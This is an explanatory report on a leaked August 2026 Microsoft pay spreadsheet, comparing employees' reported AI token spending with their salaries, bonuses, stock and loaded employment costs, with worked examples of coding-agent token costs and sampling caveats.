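# AI spending per employee compared with pay in the leaked Microsoft spreadsheet of August 2026

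## What the Microsoft spreadsheet recorded

In the summer of 2026, several hundred Microsoft employees in the United States entered the cost of their AI use in an internal spreadsheet. The median was about $300 over 28 days, and the highest entry was $28,000. Staff use the spreadsheet mainly to compare pay, and it lists annual base salaries, before bonuses and stock, from $111,000 to $450,000. Business Insider obtained the spreadsheet and analysed the AI figures in late August, and outlets in several countries then repeated its findings.

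The salaries cover a year and the AI figures cover four weeks, so the two ranges are not directly comparable. The AI figures give the dollar value of the AI use that Microsoft's systems count against each person. Microsoft bears this cost, although some headlines read as if employees did. For scale, The Next Web's *Microsoft staff are burning a median $300 a month on AI* (2026) cites the price of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft sells for use with its office programs. A seat costs $30 a month, a tenth of the median in the spreadsheet. Someone who only asks an assistant to draft emails would struggle to reach $300, so people who reach or far exceed that amount are probably using AI differently.

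### Tokens and coding agents

AI companies charge for much of this use by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. A token is often part of a word. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Customers pay for the text they send to the model (input tokens) and the text it produces (output tokens), usually at different rates. Output tokens include the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer, which users pay for but don't see.

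An ordinary chat is cheap by this measure. Someone who pastes in a page of code and asks what is wrong with it might send a thousand tokens and get a few hundred back.

A coding agent is an AI tool that works through a programming task in many steps. Given a bug report, it might search the project's files, open a few, edit one, run the tests, read the error message and try again. Each step requires a new call to the model. The model retains nothing from the previous call, so the agent resends the whole record of the task: the original request, every file opened so far, every test result and every earlier reply. In *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, Smith (2026) compares this growing record to a snowball.

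Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record. The first call then sends 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and the fiftieth 100,000. Over the whole task the model processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens, although the finished record is only 100,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the total.

*FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) traced one repair by Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, that took 50 calls and 2.70 million tokens. The agent found the right file on its second call, then used 27 more calls to read related tests before it changed anything and another 21 to check the change. The average across the set of programming problems that included this one was 3.7 million tokens per problem.

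About 98% of those tokens were "cache reads", meaning text that the model had already processed in an earlier call. Providers bill this text at a steep discount, so spending grows more slowly than the token count. But *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) broke down the costs of one model and found that cache reads were the largest item at every stage of the work because there were so many of them.

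The same researchers ran agents with eight different models on 500 programming problems, four times each, and compared their token use with that of other uses of AI. Agentic coding took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code with several exchanges, and about 3,500 times as many as a single question that called for reasoning. When an agent tackled the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and up to 30 times as many in extreme cases. The difficulty of a task did not reliably predict its token use either. Of the tasks that human experts expected to finish within 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task in the group rated at over an hour.

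An employee who keeps agents running all day may use a thousand times as many tokens as one who chats with an assistant, yet both fill in the same column of the spreadsheet. Even two engineers with similar work can end the month with very different token totals, because token use depends heavily on how the agent goes about the task. When Sepidband and colleagues had Claude Code first plan the change on a diagram of the program's logic, it made the same repair in 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens, about a fifth of the original total. One should therefore expect a very wide spread in the AI column, even if every contributor entered the right number.

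### The spreadsheet and its AI column

Microsoft employees have shared their pay in this way for several years, around when the company tells them their new salaries and bonuses. Benzinga described a 2024 edition with over 500 submissions from people who said they worked for Microsoft in the United States. By late August 2025, that year's edition had more than 850 entries, according to HRKatha's *Microsoft pay data surfaces as employees share compensation online* (2025). Contributors voluntarily and anonymously enter their base salary, raise, cash bonus and stock award.

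The 2026 edition had a new column headed "AI $ Usage Per Month". Employees could take the figure from an internal tool that shows their own AI use and its cost. A Microsoft spokesperson said the tool was still in early testing, according to Eastmoney's *微软员工自曝AI账单* (2026), a Chinese retelling of the analysis. When the spreadsheet leaked, it had entries from nearly 600 US employees, about 350 of whom had filled in the AI column. InternetUA's *Працівник Microsoft витратив 28 тисяч доларів на використання ШІ за місяць* (2026) gives the same counts.

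The heading refers to a month, but the published figures are for 28 days. An average calendar month is about 9% longer, so anyone who entered a calendar month's use would have slightly overstated it relative to the other entries. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties, but it means a year contains 13 of these periods rather than 12.

The outlets that print these figures all draw on one analysis of one document, so their agreement makes copying errors less likely but is not evidence that the entries are true. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Tokenmaxxing King Spent $28,000 on AI in a Single Month*, credits Business Insider with the leak but takes the details from Gadget Review, a technology site. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* also relies on Gadget Review. Business Insider cautioned that the spreadsheet is not Microsoft's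 official pay database, and People Matters' *Internal Microsoft compensation data leaked, offering rare look into employee pay* repeats that warning. Business Insider also looked for a link between AI use and rewards and found no meaningful one.

### Spending by division

The medians differ a good deal between parts of the company. TechRadar lists them for seven divisions, along with the highest entry in four.

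| Division | Median over 28 days | Highest reported entry |
|---|---|---|
| CoreAI | $975 | $16,000 |
| Security | $526 | $10,000 |
| Microsoft AI | $490 | not given |
| Cloud and AI | $325 | $15,000 |
| Experiences and Devices | $250 | not given |
| Azure | $241 | not given |
| Customer and Partner Solutions | $134 | $28,000 |

Median AI spending in CoreAI, which builds AI tools for programmers, is about seven times that in Customer and Partner Solutions, which sells to and supports Microsoft's customers. This is roughly what one would expect, since people who write software all day have more occasion to run coding agents. The order of the divisions in between is less reliable. If the 350 entries were spread evenly over the seven divisions, each would have 50, and some surely have fewer. In a random sample of 50 people, the division's true median could plausibly lie anywhere between the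 18th and 33rd entries, ranked by size. Because spending is so uneven, those two entries may be far apart. The $9 difference between Azure and Experiences and Devices is too small to mean anything, and even the order of Security and Microsoft AI could easily be an accident of who took part.

Reported spending varies much more within divisions than between them. The highest entry is 16 times the median in CoreAI and 46 times the median in Cloud and AI. In Customer and Partner Solutions, which has the lowest median of the seven divisions and the highest single entry, it is 209 times the median. Landymore notes that some employees reported more than $10,000 while others, sometimes in the same department, reported tens of dollars.

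For this reason, the median is a poor guide to the total bill. If all 350 contributors had spent exactly $300, the total would have been $105,000. The four highest entries in the table add up to $69,000, about two-thirds of that sum. The average must therefore be higher than the median, and it could be several times higher. The median is useful for knowing what a typical contributor spent, but estimating Microsoft's total bill requires the average, which the published accounts leave out.

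### How far the sample can be trusted

Microsoft had about 223,000 employees worldwide on June 30, 2026, so the 350 AI figures cover about 0.16% of them. All the entries come from the US, where the share is somewhat larger. We think the small share is the wrong thing to worry about, though news reports tend to present it as the main weakness of the data. A random sample of 350 employees, with their figures read off the tool, would have been quite good. Its median would fall between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the whole workforce in 19 cases out of 20, and a workforce of 20,000 would give nearly the same result as one of 223,000.

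These contributors selected themselves by opening the spreadsheet and then filling in a column that some 250 others left blank. If their decision to take part was related to how much AI they used, the median is biased, and more volunteers would not have corrected it.

The figures may well be too high. Heavy users had more to show, while someone whose tool showed $4 may not have bothered to report it. Some heavy users at Microsoft had apparently been competing. Ynetnews' *$28,000 per employee in 28 days* describes employees who ran up their use with pointless prompts to look good on internal dashboards, a habit called tokenmaxxing. The tool was also in early testing, so the staff who had access to it, or had sought it out, may have been keener on AI than their colleagues.

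But the spreadsheet may also understate AI spending. Microsoft had introduced limits on its engineers' AI spending by early August, before the spreadsheet made the news, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*. An employee with a five-figure bill therefore had some reason not to report it, even on an anonymous form. Senior people may be missing too. HRKatha's article on the 2025 edition warned that better-paid employees were less likely to contribute, so the spreadsheet might understate pay. If those employees also use more AI than average, it understates AI spending as well, though we have no evidence that they do.

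Other kinds of selection have no obvious direction. The Next Web's *Microsoft employees built their own pay spreadsheet, and it shows two companies* notes that people with unusually good or bad outcomes have more reason to fill in such a form than people in the middle. That would leave the middle of the pay distribution underrepresented, but the effect on the AI figures is unclear.

The blank cells make the median uncertain even among contributors. If the 250 or so who left the AI column empty had all used no AI, the median for the full 600 would be about the 50th-lowest figure among the 350 who answered, which is below $300 and perhaps far below it. If they were all heavy users who preferred not to say, the median would be about the 50th-highest. Neither case is likely, but the spreadsheet doesn't rule out the many possibilities in between, and it has no information about the other 222,000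 or so employees. Microsoft could settle the question from its own records, but an outsider can't. Adjusting the $300 on a hunch about who likes to fill in spreadsheets would not improve it.

Data-entry errors are a separate problem, especially for the $28,000 figure, which TechRadar says is either an extreme or a mistake. Contributors typed in their own numbers and nobody checked them. A dropped decimal point would turn an ordinary $280.00 into $28,000, and the entry comes from the division where high spending was least typical. But entries of $10,000, $15,000 and $16,000 in three other divisions suggest that five-figure bills did occur, unless several people made similar mistakes. To reach $28,000 in 28 days, an employee would have to use $1,000 worth of AI a day, including weekends. That is hard to do by typing questions into a chat window but much easier with several agents running at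 once.

We lean towards thinking the entry is genuine, but without much confidence. Without it, the median would still be about $300, and the highest published entry would be the $16,000 from CoreAI.

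## What a dollar of AI spending measures

The AI figures in the Microsoft spreadsheet began as counts of tokens, and their dollar value depends heavily on the price chosen for those tokens. One programmer's monthly use would cost about $2,000 at AI companies' published prices, but the programmer pays $200 for it.

### From tokens to dollars

AI companies publish prices per million tokens, with separate rates for different kinds of token. OpenAI gives its customers this formula:

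token charge = (input tokens × input rate) + (cached input tokens × cached-input rate) + (output tokens × output rate)

OpenAI calls cache reads "cached input". OpenAI and Anthropic also charge at least a quarter more than the input rate for a cache write, which is when they first store text for reuse. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5, the model that Anthropic recommends for most everyday coding, at $4 per million input tokens, $5 for cache writes, $0.20 for cache reads and $20 for output. An output token therefore costs 100 times as much as a token read from the cache.

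In the earlier example, each of the agent's 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens to its record. Of the 2.55 million input tokens, only 100,000 are new, and the other 2.45 million come from the cache. The model in this example also writes 500 tokens at each step.

| Kind of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text (cache writes) | 100,000 | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Earlier text (cache reads) | 2,450,000 | $0.20 | $0.49 |
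| Output | 25,000 | $20.00 | $0.50 |
| Total | 2,575,000 | | $1.49 |

The three items cost almost the same, although there are about 100 times as many reread tokens as written ones. Without a cache, all the input would cost $4 per million tokens and the session would come to $10.70.

At $1.49 each, about 200 such sessions cost $300. Over 20 working days in a 28-day period, that is ten sessions a day, which one person could easily manage. The highest entry, $28,000, would take about 18,800 sessions. If each lasted ten minutes, a single agent running day and night for 28 days would complete 4,032 sessions and spend about $6,000, so the employee with that entry would have needed four or five agents running nonstop.

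Longer sessions would reach $28,000 in fewer total steps, because a session's cost grows faster than its length. With 250 steps instead of 50, a session with the same agent would cost $17.45, nearly 12 times as much for five times as many steps, and 1,600 such sessions would cost about $28,000. If the model reasoned more and wrote 5,000 tokens per step instead of 500, the original session would cost $4.50 more. Anthropic also sells a faster version of Opus 5.5 at twice the price. In its guide to Claude Code costs, Anthropic estimates that a team of agents can use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session.

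For companies that pay by the token, Claude Code's cache lasts five minutes by default, so the first message after a longer pause, such as a lunch break, makes the model process the whole conversation again. Rereading a 100,000-token conversation costs 2 cents from the cache and 50 cents without it.

Anthropic's example of an hour-long coding session costs much less, at 52.5 cents, even on the slightly more expensive Claude Opus 5. But it uses only 65,000 tokens, about a fortieth of what Sepidband and colleagues recorded for one repair, so we think it understates how many tokens a busy agent uses in an hour.

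The cost also depends heavily on the model. Here is what the 50-step session costs at the list prices of five models. The prices of the two GPT-6.2 models come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and the earlier price of GPT-5.6 Sol comes from *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

| Model | Cost of the session | Sessions in $300 | Sessions in $28,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
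| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.75 | 400 | 37,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1.49 | 200 | 18,800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before August 21, 2026 | $2.60 | 115 | 10,800 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $2.98 | 100 | 9,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $7.43 | 40 | 3,800 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's price is probably the best one to use for interpreting the spreadsheet, since Microsoft had reportedly made the model the default for some internal work by late August. At $2.60 per session, the median contributor's $300 would cover about six sessions per working day. This assumes that OpenAI charged 25% extra for cache writes, as it did after the price cut.

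### Four amounts for the same use

These are all list prices, the published rates for outside customers. Large customers may pay less because Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case, and any customer willing to wait for results can have work done in batches at half price. Claude Code calculates the dollar figure it shows users by multiplying token counts by standard list rates, without these discounts, and Anthropic warns that the figure may differ from the actual bill.

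A subscriber pays a flat fee instead. In *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) estimated that he uses about $1,000 worth of tokens a month from each of Anthropic and OpenAI. He pays each company $100 for an individual plan, so about $2,000 of use costs him $200. Larger companies can no longer buy these plans. Anthropic charges organisations for Claude Enterprise by the seat and by usage.

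Willison may be right that the individual plans are subsidized, but a fee of a tenth of the tokens' list price doesn't prove it. The providers would still cover their costs if running the models cost less than a tenth of that price. If it cost more, subscribers who barely use their plans might make up the difference.

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, has been more open about its losses on heavy users. Customers of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, could pay the same for a quick question as for an agent session lasting hours. GitHub (2026) said it had absorbed much of the rising cost of running the models and could not keep doing so. On June 1, 2026, it began charging for tokens at published rates. Even then, customers' payments didn't exactly match their use. Through August, existing customers on the Enterprise plan paid $39 per employee each month and received $70 of AI use.

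An internal charge is the amount a company books against one of its own divisions. The company can base it on the list price, the running cost or something in between, and no money leaves the company when the division pays. Moore (2026) reports in *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* that Microsoft's divisions had targets for their token spending by early August. Microsoft must therefore have some rate for converting tokens into dollars, but it hasn't published one.

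The running cost is what a company spends to operate the model, including electricity and the declining value of its chips. Companies rarely disclose it, but their discounts offer a clue. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80% in the summer of 2026. If OpenAI still covered its costs after the cut, running Luna cost at most a fifth of the original price. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's batch work costs at most half the list price to run. But a company competing for customers can sell below cost for a while, and batch jobs may use computers that would otherwise sit idle. The discounts therefore make a large gap between list price and running cost plausible, but they don't establish its size.

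### Which amount Microsoft's tool shows

The published accounts of the spreadsheet don't specify which of these amounts its contributors copied. TechRadar describes the column as spending in "USD equivalent", which would fit a token count converted at list prices, but the phrase is TechRadar's own. We can rule out a flat subscription fee, since everyone on the same plan would have had the same figure. A list price seems most likely, because it is the simplest rate to apply and Claude Code already uses list prices. An internal rate is also quite possible.

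Microsoft is an unusual customer because it supplies part of what it uses. When an employee calls an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts in its own data centres, the company's immediate expense is the running cost plus anything it owes OpenAI for the use. For customers who rent Claude through Foundry, Microsoft's service for AI models, Anthropic calculates the bill at its standard rates less any negotiated discount. If Microsoft's own staff use Claude on similar terms, much of the amount on their screens is a payment to another company. Anthropic is also buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026).

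The true cost to Microsoft could therefore be well below the figure shown. The table below gives each level of spending as a percentage of an illustrative $200,000 base salary, assuming that the spending continues for a full year of thirteen 28-day periods.

| True cost as a share of the figure shown | Yearly cost at $300 per period | Yearly cost at $28,000 per period |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $3,900 (2.0%) | $364,000 (182%) |
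| Half | $1,950 (1.0%) | $182,000 (91%) |
| A quarter | $975 (0.5%) | $91,000 (46%) |

The uncertainty hardly matters for the median contributor, because AI costs a small fraction of the salary in every row. But it matters for the highest entry, where AI could cost more than the salary or less than half of it.

The list price may also be a reasonable measure of what staff use costs Microsoft. When employees use its computers, Microsoft can't sell that computing to anyone else. If a customer would have bought it, Microsoft loses what the customer would have paid, however cheap the model is to run, but if the computers would have stood idle, it loses little more than the cost of the electricity. The cost therefore depends on how busy the data centres are, and may well differ between a Monday morning and a Sunday night.

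Capacity seems to have been tight at least at GitHub in the spring of 2026. Citing reliability and performance, GitHub stopped letting companies sign up for Copilot Business on their own and changed its individual plans. But GitHub was also a few weeks from ending flat pricing, which gave it a financial reason to keep heavy users out, so this is thin evidence of a shortage. If Microsoft was turning customers away, the list price less a typical discount is a better estimate of the cost of its employees' AI use than the running cost is.

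### Why bills can rise while prices fall

Ramp, which handles corporate spending, tracks the effective price of tokens, the amount American businesses on its platform actually pay per million. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put that price at a peak of $1.15 in March 2026 and 68 cents in September, a fall of 41%.

Both figures look low beside Claude Opus 5.5's list prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, probably because most tokens are read from a cache at a much lower price. In *The Pulse*, Gergely reports that token use in Cursor, a coding tool, is 90% cache reads, 7% ordinary input, 2.5% cache writes and 0.6% output. A million tokens in those proportions would cost 71 cents on Opus 5.5 and $1.11 on the older Opus 4.7, which charges $5 for input and $25 for output. These costs closely match Ramp's two figures partly by luck, since businesses use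 many models. But the comparison shows that input and output prices alone can mislead. Those prices are only 20% lower on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 4.7, while the typical million tokens costs 36% less, mostly because Anthropic made cache reads 60% cheaper.

Price cuts caused only part of the fall that Ramp measured. Ramp's chief economist told Fortune that customers were also moving to cheaper models (Roytburg 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). The most advanced models' share of token use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. A company that switches to a cheaper model pays a lower effective price even if no provider has changed its rates. By September, businesses were paying an average of 48 cents per million tokens at OpenAI and 90 cents at Anthropic.

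List prices have continued to fall since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 for input and $40 for output, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. OpenAI made the same reductions from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra and cut the price of cached input by 60%.

A bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. With the effective price down 41%, a company that used 69% more tokens in September than in March would have paid about the same in both months, and any further growth would have raised its bill. Companies adopting coding agents can easily exceed that growth, even if only a few employees move from chatting with an assistant to running agents.

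Lower prices also encourage people to use AI more. A team might not pay $7.43 to have Claude Opus 4.1 check a minor change to a program, but it might pay $1.49 to have Opus 5.5 do it. If it then orders six checks where it used to order one, its bill rises from $7.43 to $8.94, even though each check costs a fifth as much.

The reported average cost of Claude Code per developer has risen. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave averages of $6 a day and $50 to $60 a month, using Claude Sonnet 4. In 2026, the company put them at about $13 per active day and $150 to $250 a month. Meanwhile, the input price of its mid-range models fell from $3 per million tokens for Sonnet 4 to $2 for Sonnet 5.5.

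The monthly cost rose faster than the daily cost, which suggests that developers were using the tool on more days, perhaps fifteen a month instead of nine. The daily cost also doubled. Longer sessions with more agents or a move from Sonnet to the more expensive Opus models could explain that, and the averages don't separate the two.

For the same reason, a change in someone's monthly AI spending is a poor measure of how their use has changed. At Ramp's effective prices, $300 bought about 260 million tokens in March and 440 million in September. An employee who reported $300 in both months would have increased their use by more than two-thirds.

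However, AI spending can fall even while use grows. Ramp found that businesses were still buying more tokens in the late summer, but suspected that the increase was too small to make up for lower prices. Among the firms that spend most on AI, spending per employee fell by nearly 10% in August, though some of that may be because engineers were on holiday.

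## What an employee costs, and the ratio of AI spending to pay

Multiplying the 28-day AI spending figures by 365/28, or about 13.04, gives yearly amounts that can be compared with pay. The median of $300 becomes about $3,900 a year, CoreAI's median of $975 becomes $12,700, and the highest entry, $28,000, becomes $365,000. These amounts use the AI spending figures as listed, but Microsoft's actual cost may be well below them.

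The yearly median equals 3.5% of the lowest base salary in the spreadsheet, $111,000, and 0.9% of the highest, $450,000. The percentages are lower when the cost of an employee also includes stock, bonuses and benefits, and much lower for the most senior engineers.

### Base salaries, bonuses and stock

Microsoft ranks its employees by numbered levels. Entry-level engineers are typically at levels 57 to 59, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Top Engineers Earn Salaries of Over $400,000*. Senior engineers start at level 63, principal engineers at 65 and partners at 68. "Distinguished" employees hold the top level, 70.

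People Matters gives the salaries that contributors reported at levels 59 and 67. The table's two middle rows come from Wilkins (2026), *Huge Leak Shows Microsoft Salaries That'll Make You Jump Out the Window*.

| Level | Base salary | Highest cash bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | $111,000 to $134,000 | not given |
| 59 and 60 | $111,000 to $155,500 | $25,000 |
| 63 and 64 | $136,400 to $245,000 | $60,000 |
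| 67 | $239,100 to $280,000 | $110,000 |

The ranges overlap, so a contributor who earns $140,000 could be close to entry level or a senior engineer. Some Microsoft employees earn less than anyone in the table. The internal pay guidelines that TechRepublic describes start at $83,000 for entry-level engineers, and $3,900 of AI spending would be 4.7% of that. Contractors, who do much of the lowest-paid work, don't appear in the spreadsheet.

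Raises were small. The Next Web reports a range of 0% to 3.5% across the sample, and People Matters reports 0.5% to 1% at level 67. The sample may have missed the largest raises. A November article in the Tamil newspaper Dinamani (2026) reports that 91% of Microsoft's employees got 5% or less. If that is right, about 9% got more than 5%, but no contributor to the spreadsheet reported a raise that large. Promotions might explain the difference if contributors left out the raises that came with them.

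Stock awards vary far more than base salaries. The highest base salary is about four times the lowest, while the largest stock award, $1.4 million in Cloud and AI, is at least 140 times the smallest. The largest awards in Azure and Microsoft AI were $294,000 and $140,000. The Next Web reports that engineers who work on generative AI get larger initial grants than others at their level, and more frequent extra awards outside the yearly review. Companies typically use such awards to keep employees a competitor might hire. Two engineers with the same level and base salary can therefore cost Microsoft very different amounts.

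Press accounts disagree about the highest and lowest bonuses and the smallest stock award. The Next Web gives $110,000 as the highest bonus and $10,000 as the smallest stock award, whereas People Matters gives $300,000 and $9,000, both in Cloud and AI. The Next Web gives the lowest bonus as $2,000, and Wilkins gives it as zero. The top bonus figures probably differ so much because they come from different parts of the same spreadsheet, since $110,000 is also the highest bonus at level 67, the last level for which The Next Web gives a salary.

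A $300,000 bonus is plausible for someone more senior. At level 70, the pay guidelines allow a salary of up to $408,000 and a bonus of up to 90% of salary, or about $367,000. The $450,000 base salary is harder to explain, because it's 10% above the maximum salary at that level. Microsoft may have raised the limit or made an exception, or the contributor may have mistyped the figure or included other pay.

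### Total compensation and loaded cost

Total compensation is base salary plus the cash bonus and the yearly value of stock awards. For junior staff, it isn't much higher than base salary. Neowin's *Microsoft employees leak details about their salaries* gives ranges from an earlier edition of the spreadsheet. At level 60, base salaries ran from $111,000 to $160,000, bonuses from $9,300 to $21,700 and stock awards from $7,200 to $20,000. Total compensation would be $127,500 at the bottom of all three ranges, or 15% more than base salary, and $201,700 at the top, or 26% more.

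At the highest levels, most of the pay is bonus and stock, so comparing AI spending with base salary alone can make AI look more expensive than the engineer when it isn't. Benzinga's figures from the 2024 edition put level 68 at $269,000 in base salary and $862,000 in total, and level 69 at $290,000 and $1.23 million. Base salary was 31% of total compensation at level 68 and 24% at level 69. An engineer at level 68 who spent $28,000 on AI every 28 days would spend the equivalent of 136% of base salary in a year, or 42% of total compensation.

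The yearly value of stock is less certain than that of a salary because companies usually hand over the shares in instalments over several years, and the share price can change in the meantime. If the $1.4 million award were a one-off spread over four years, it would be worth $350,000 a year at the original price. But someone who gets a similar award every year receives instalments from several awards at once, and after a few years these add up to about one full award per year. The Next Web describes the awards in the spreadsheet as annual, so counting each in full is reasonable for people who have been at Microsoft for a few years.

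Loaded cost also includes benefits such as health insurance, payroll taxes and other employment costs. The spreadsheet has no column for these, but national averages give a rough idea. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026), released in September, puts the average cost of a full-time worker in American private industry at $54.00 per hour worked. Wages and salaries account for $36.97 of this and benefits for $17.03, or 31.5%.

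One can't simply add 31.5% to a salary, because it is a share of the total cost rather than a markup on wages. The markup is 17.03/36.97, or 46%. But the Bureau counts paid leave as a benefit, at $4.40 an hour, whereas a yearly salary already covers holidays and vacation. Moving paid leave to the salary side gives:

other benefits as a share of salary = (17.03 − 4.40) / (36.97 + 4.40) = 12.63 / 41.37 = 30.5%

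A base salary of $111,000 would then come with about $34,000 in benefits and payroll taxes. The mistaken 31.5% gives nearly the same amount because its two errors almost cancel out.

The average may not fit Microsoft's engineers, since $36.97 an hour is about $77,000 for a year of 2,080 paid hours. Benefits are likely to be a smaller share of a high salary, because employers pay Social Security tax only on earnings up to a yearly limit and health insurance needn't cost more for a director than for a new hire. The 30.5% markup is therefore probably too high for someone paid $280,000.

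The choice of measure matters more for heavy AI users than for typical ones. A hypothetical employee earns a base salary of $200,000, a bonus of $30,000 and stock worth $50,000 a year.

| Measure of pay | Yearly amount | AI spending at $300 per 28 days | AI spending at $28,000 per 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base salary | $200,000 | 2.0% | 1.8 times |
| Total compensation | $280,000 | 1.4% | 1.3 times |
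| Loaded cost | $341,000 | 1.1% | 1.1 times |

The last row applies the 30.5% markup to the base salary, though a markup that large may be too high at this level of pay. The row also counts a little money twice, because the Bureau counts some bonuses as benefits, but it leaves out office space and equipment. For an employee who spends the median amount, AI costs one or two percent of pay on any of the three measures. At the highest rate, AI costs almost twice the base salary but only slightly more than the loaded cost.

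### AI spending as a share of base salary

Base salary is still the most practical measure for comparing levels and divisions, because it is the only one with a full published range for most of them. The median AI spending of $3,900 a year is 3.5% of the lowest salary at level 59 and 1.4% of the highest at level 67. These percentages assume the same AI spending at both levels. Senior people may well spend more or less than junior ones, but the published figures break spending down by division, not level.

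The percentages are small partly because Microsoft pays well. Wilkins cites a median American income of $53,010 in 2025, and $3,900 is 7.4% of that.

The highest entry, at $365,000 a year, would be 3.3 times the $111,000 salary, 1.3 times the $280,000 salary and 0.8 times the $450,000 salary. AI spending equals a $111,000 salary at about $8,500 per 28 days, a $200,000 salary at $15,300 and a $280,000 salary at $21,500.

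Several of the large entries could be above or below base salary at a yearly rate, depending on what the employee earns. The $10,000 entry from Security comes to about $130,000 a year, which is more than the lowest salary in that division but only 56% of the highest. The $15,000 entry from Cloud and AI comes to $196,000, or between 0.4 and 1.8 times a salary there. The employee who reported $28,000 almost certainly spent at a rate above base salary. The salary would otherwise have to be more than $365,000, and only Cloud and AI has a published range that goes that high.

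The next table sets each division's median AI spending, as TechRadar gives it, against the lowest and highest base salaries that People Matters lists.

| Division | Median AI spending per year | Base salaries | Share of lowest salary | Share of highest salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | $6,900 | $122,000 to $232,000 | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Microsoft AI | $6,400 | $134,000 to $232,000 | 4.8% | 2.8% |
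| Cloud and AI | $4,200 | $111,000 to $450,000 | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Experiences and Devices | $3,300 | $115,000 to $253,100 | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Azure | $3,100 | $123,000 to $252,000 | 2.6% | 1.2% |

The median of contributors' individual ratios of AI spending to salary must lie between the two percentages in the table, whatever each person earned. Nobody in Security earns less than the lowest salary there, so dividing everyone's AI spending by that salary can't understate anyone's ratio. The median calculated this way is 5.6%, which is therefore the upper limit. Dividing by the highest salary gives the lower limit of 3.0% in the same way. For the whole spreadsheet, the limits are 0.9% and 3.5%. These limits apply only to people who contributed, and only if the published ranges include the salary of everyone who filled in the AI column.

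The limits are far apart in Cloud and AI because the lower one depends on the $450,000 salary. If the highest salary there were $280,000, the lower limit would be 1.5% instead of 0.9%.

People Matters lists no salaries for CoreAI or Customer and Partner Solutions. The salary range for the whole spreadsheet would give a median ratio of 2.8% to 11.5% in CoreAI and 0.4% to 1.6% in Customer and Partner Solutions. CoreAI's true range is probably narrower, but even 2.8% is above the upper limit for Azure, so the typical contributor in CoreAI spends more on AI relative to salary than the typical contributor in Azure.

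### AI spending and the size of a raise

A 2% raise on a $200,000 salary is $4,000, almost exactly the median yearly AI spending per contributor. At level 67, where raises were between 0.5% and 1%, a contributor would have gained at most $2,800 a year, less than that median. CoreAI's median AI spending of $12,700 is 6.4% of a $200,000 salary, well above the largest percentage raise in the sample.

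A few thousand dollars of AI spending is small compared with a salary but large compared with an annual raise, which is what employees negotiate over. Someone with a 0% raise might understandably resent a colleague's AI bill. But a raise is a longer commitment than AI spending. It is hard to take back, later raises build on it, and a bonus set as a percentage of salary grows with it, while Microsoft can reduce AI spending from one month to the next.

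The similar size of the two amounts also doesn't show that Microsoft paid for AI with money it would otherwise have spent on raises. The Next Web also reports no link between employees' AI use and their rewards, but that can't settle the question, because a company short of money for raises could hold them down for everyone, however much AI each person used.

### Medians, averages and single months

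Dividing the median AI spending by a median salary can give a figure far from the typical employee's ratio. For example, two companies could each have three employees, with yearly AI bills of $1,000, $4,000 and $12,000 and salaries of $120,000, $200,000 and $280,000, and differ only in which employee earns which salary.

| Yearly AI spending | Salary in company A | Ratio in A | Salary in company B | Ratio in B |
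|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $280,000 | 0.4% | $120,000 | 0.8% |
| $4,000 | $120,000 | 3.3% | $280,000 | 1.4% |
| $12,000 | $200,000 | 6.0% | $200,000 | 6.0% |

Dividing the median AI bill by the median salary gives 2.0% in both companies, but the median of the individual employees' ratios is 3.3% in company A and 1.4% in company B. The Microsoft spreadsheet has a column for each amount, so someone with the document could divide each contributor's AI spending by that person's salary and take the median. The press accounts don't include the rows, so their readers can only work out limits on that median.

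Multiplying the median by the number of employees is also wrong. The calculation is tempting: $3,900 times 223,000 employees is about $870 million a year. But the total depends on the average, which the four largest known entries, $69,000 between them, pull above the median. At least 175 of the 350 contributors reported about $300 or more. Even if the other 171 of these had spent exactly $300 and everyone in the lower half had spent nothing, the average would be:

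(171 × $300 + $69,000) / 350 = $344

This is the lowest possible average. The real one is surely higher, because people in the lower half spent something and some in the upper half spent more than $300. If the average were three times the median, it would be $11,700 a year, or 5.9% of a $200,000 salary. The average ratio is more useful for a company's budget than the median ratio, because the company also pays for its heavy users.

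Microsoft's true total could still be below $870 million, because the contributors are volunteers in the United States and may use much more AI than the rest of the workforce. The spreadsheet doesn't show whether this error is larger than the one that makes the estimate too low.

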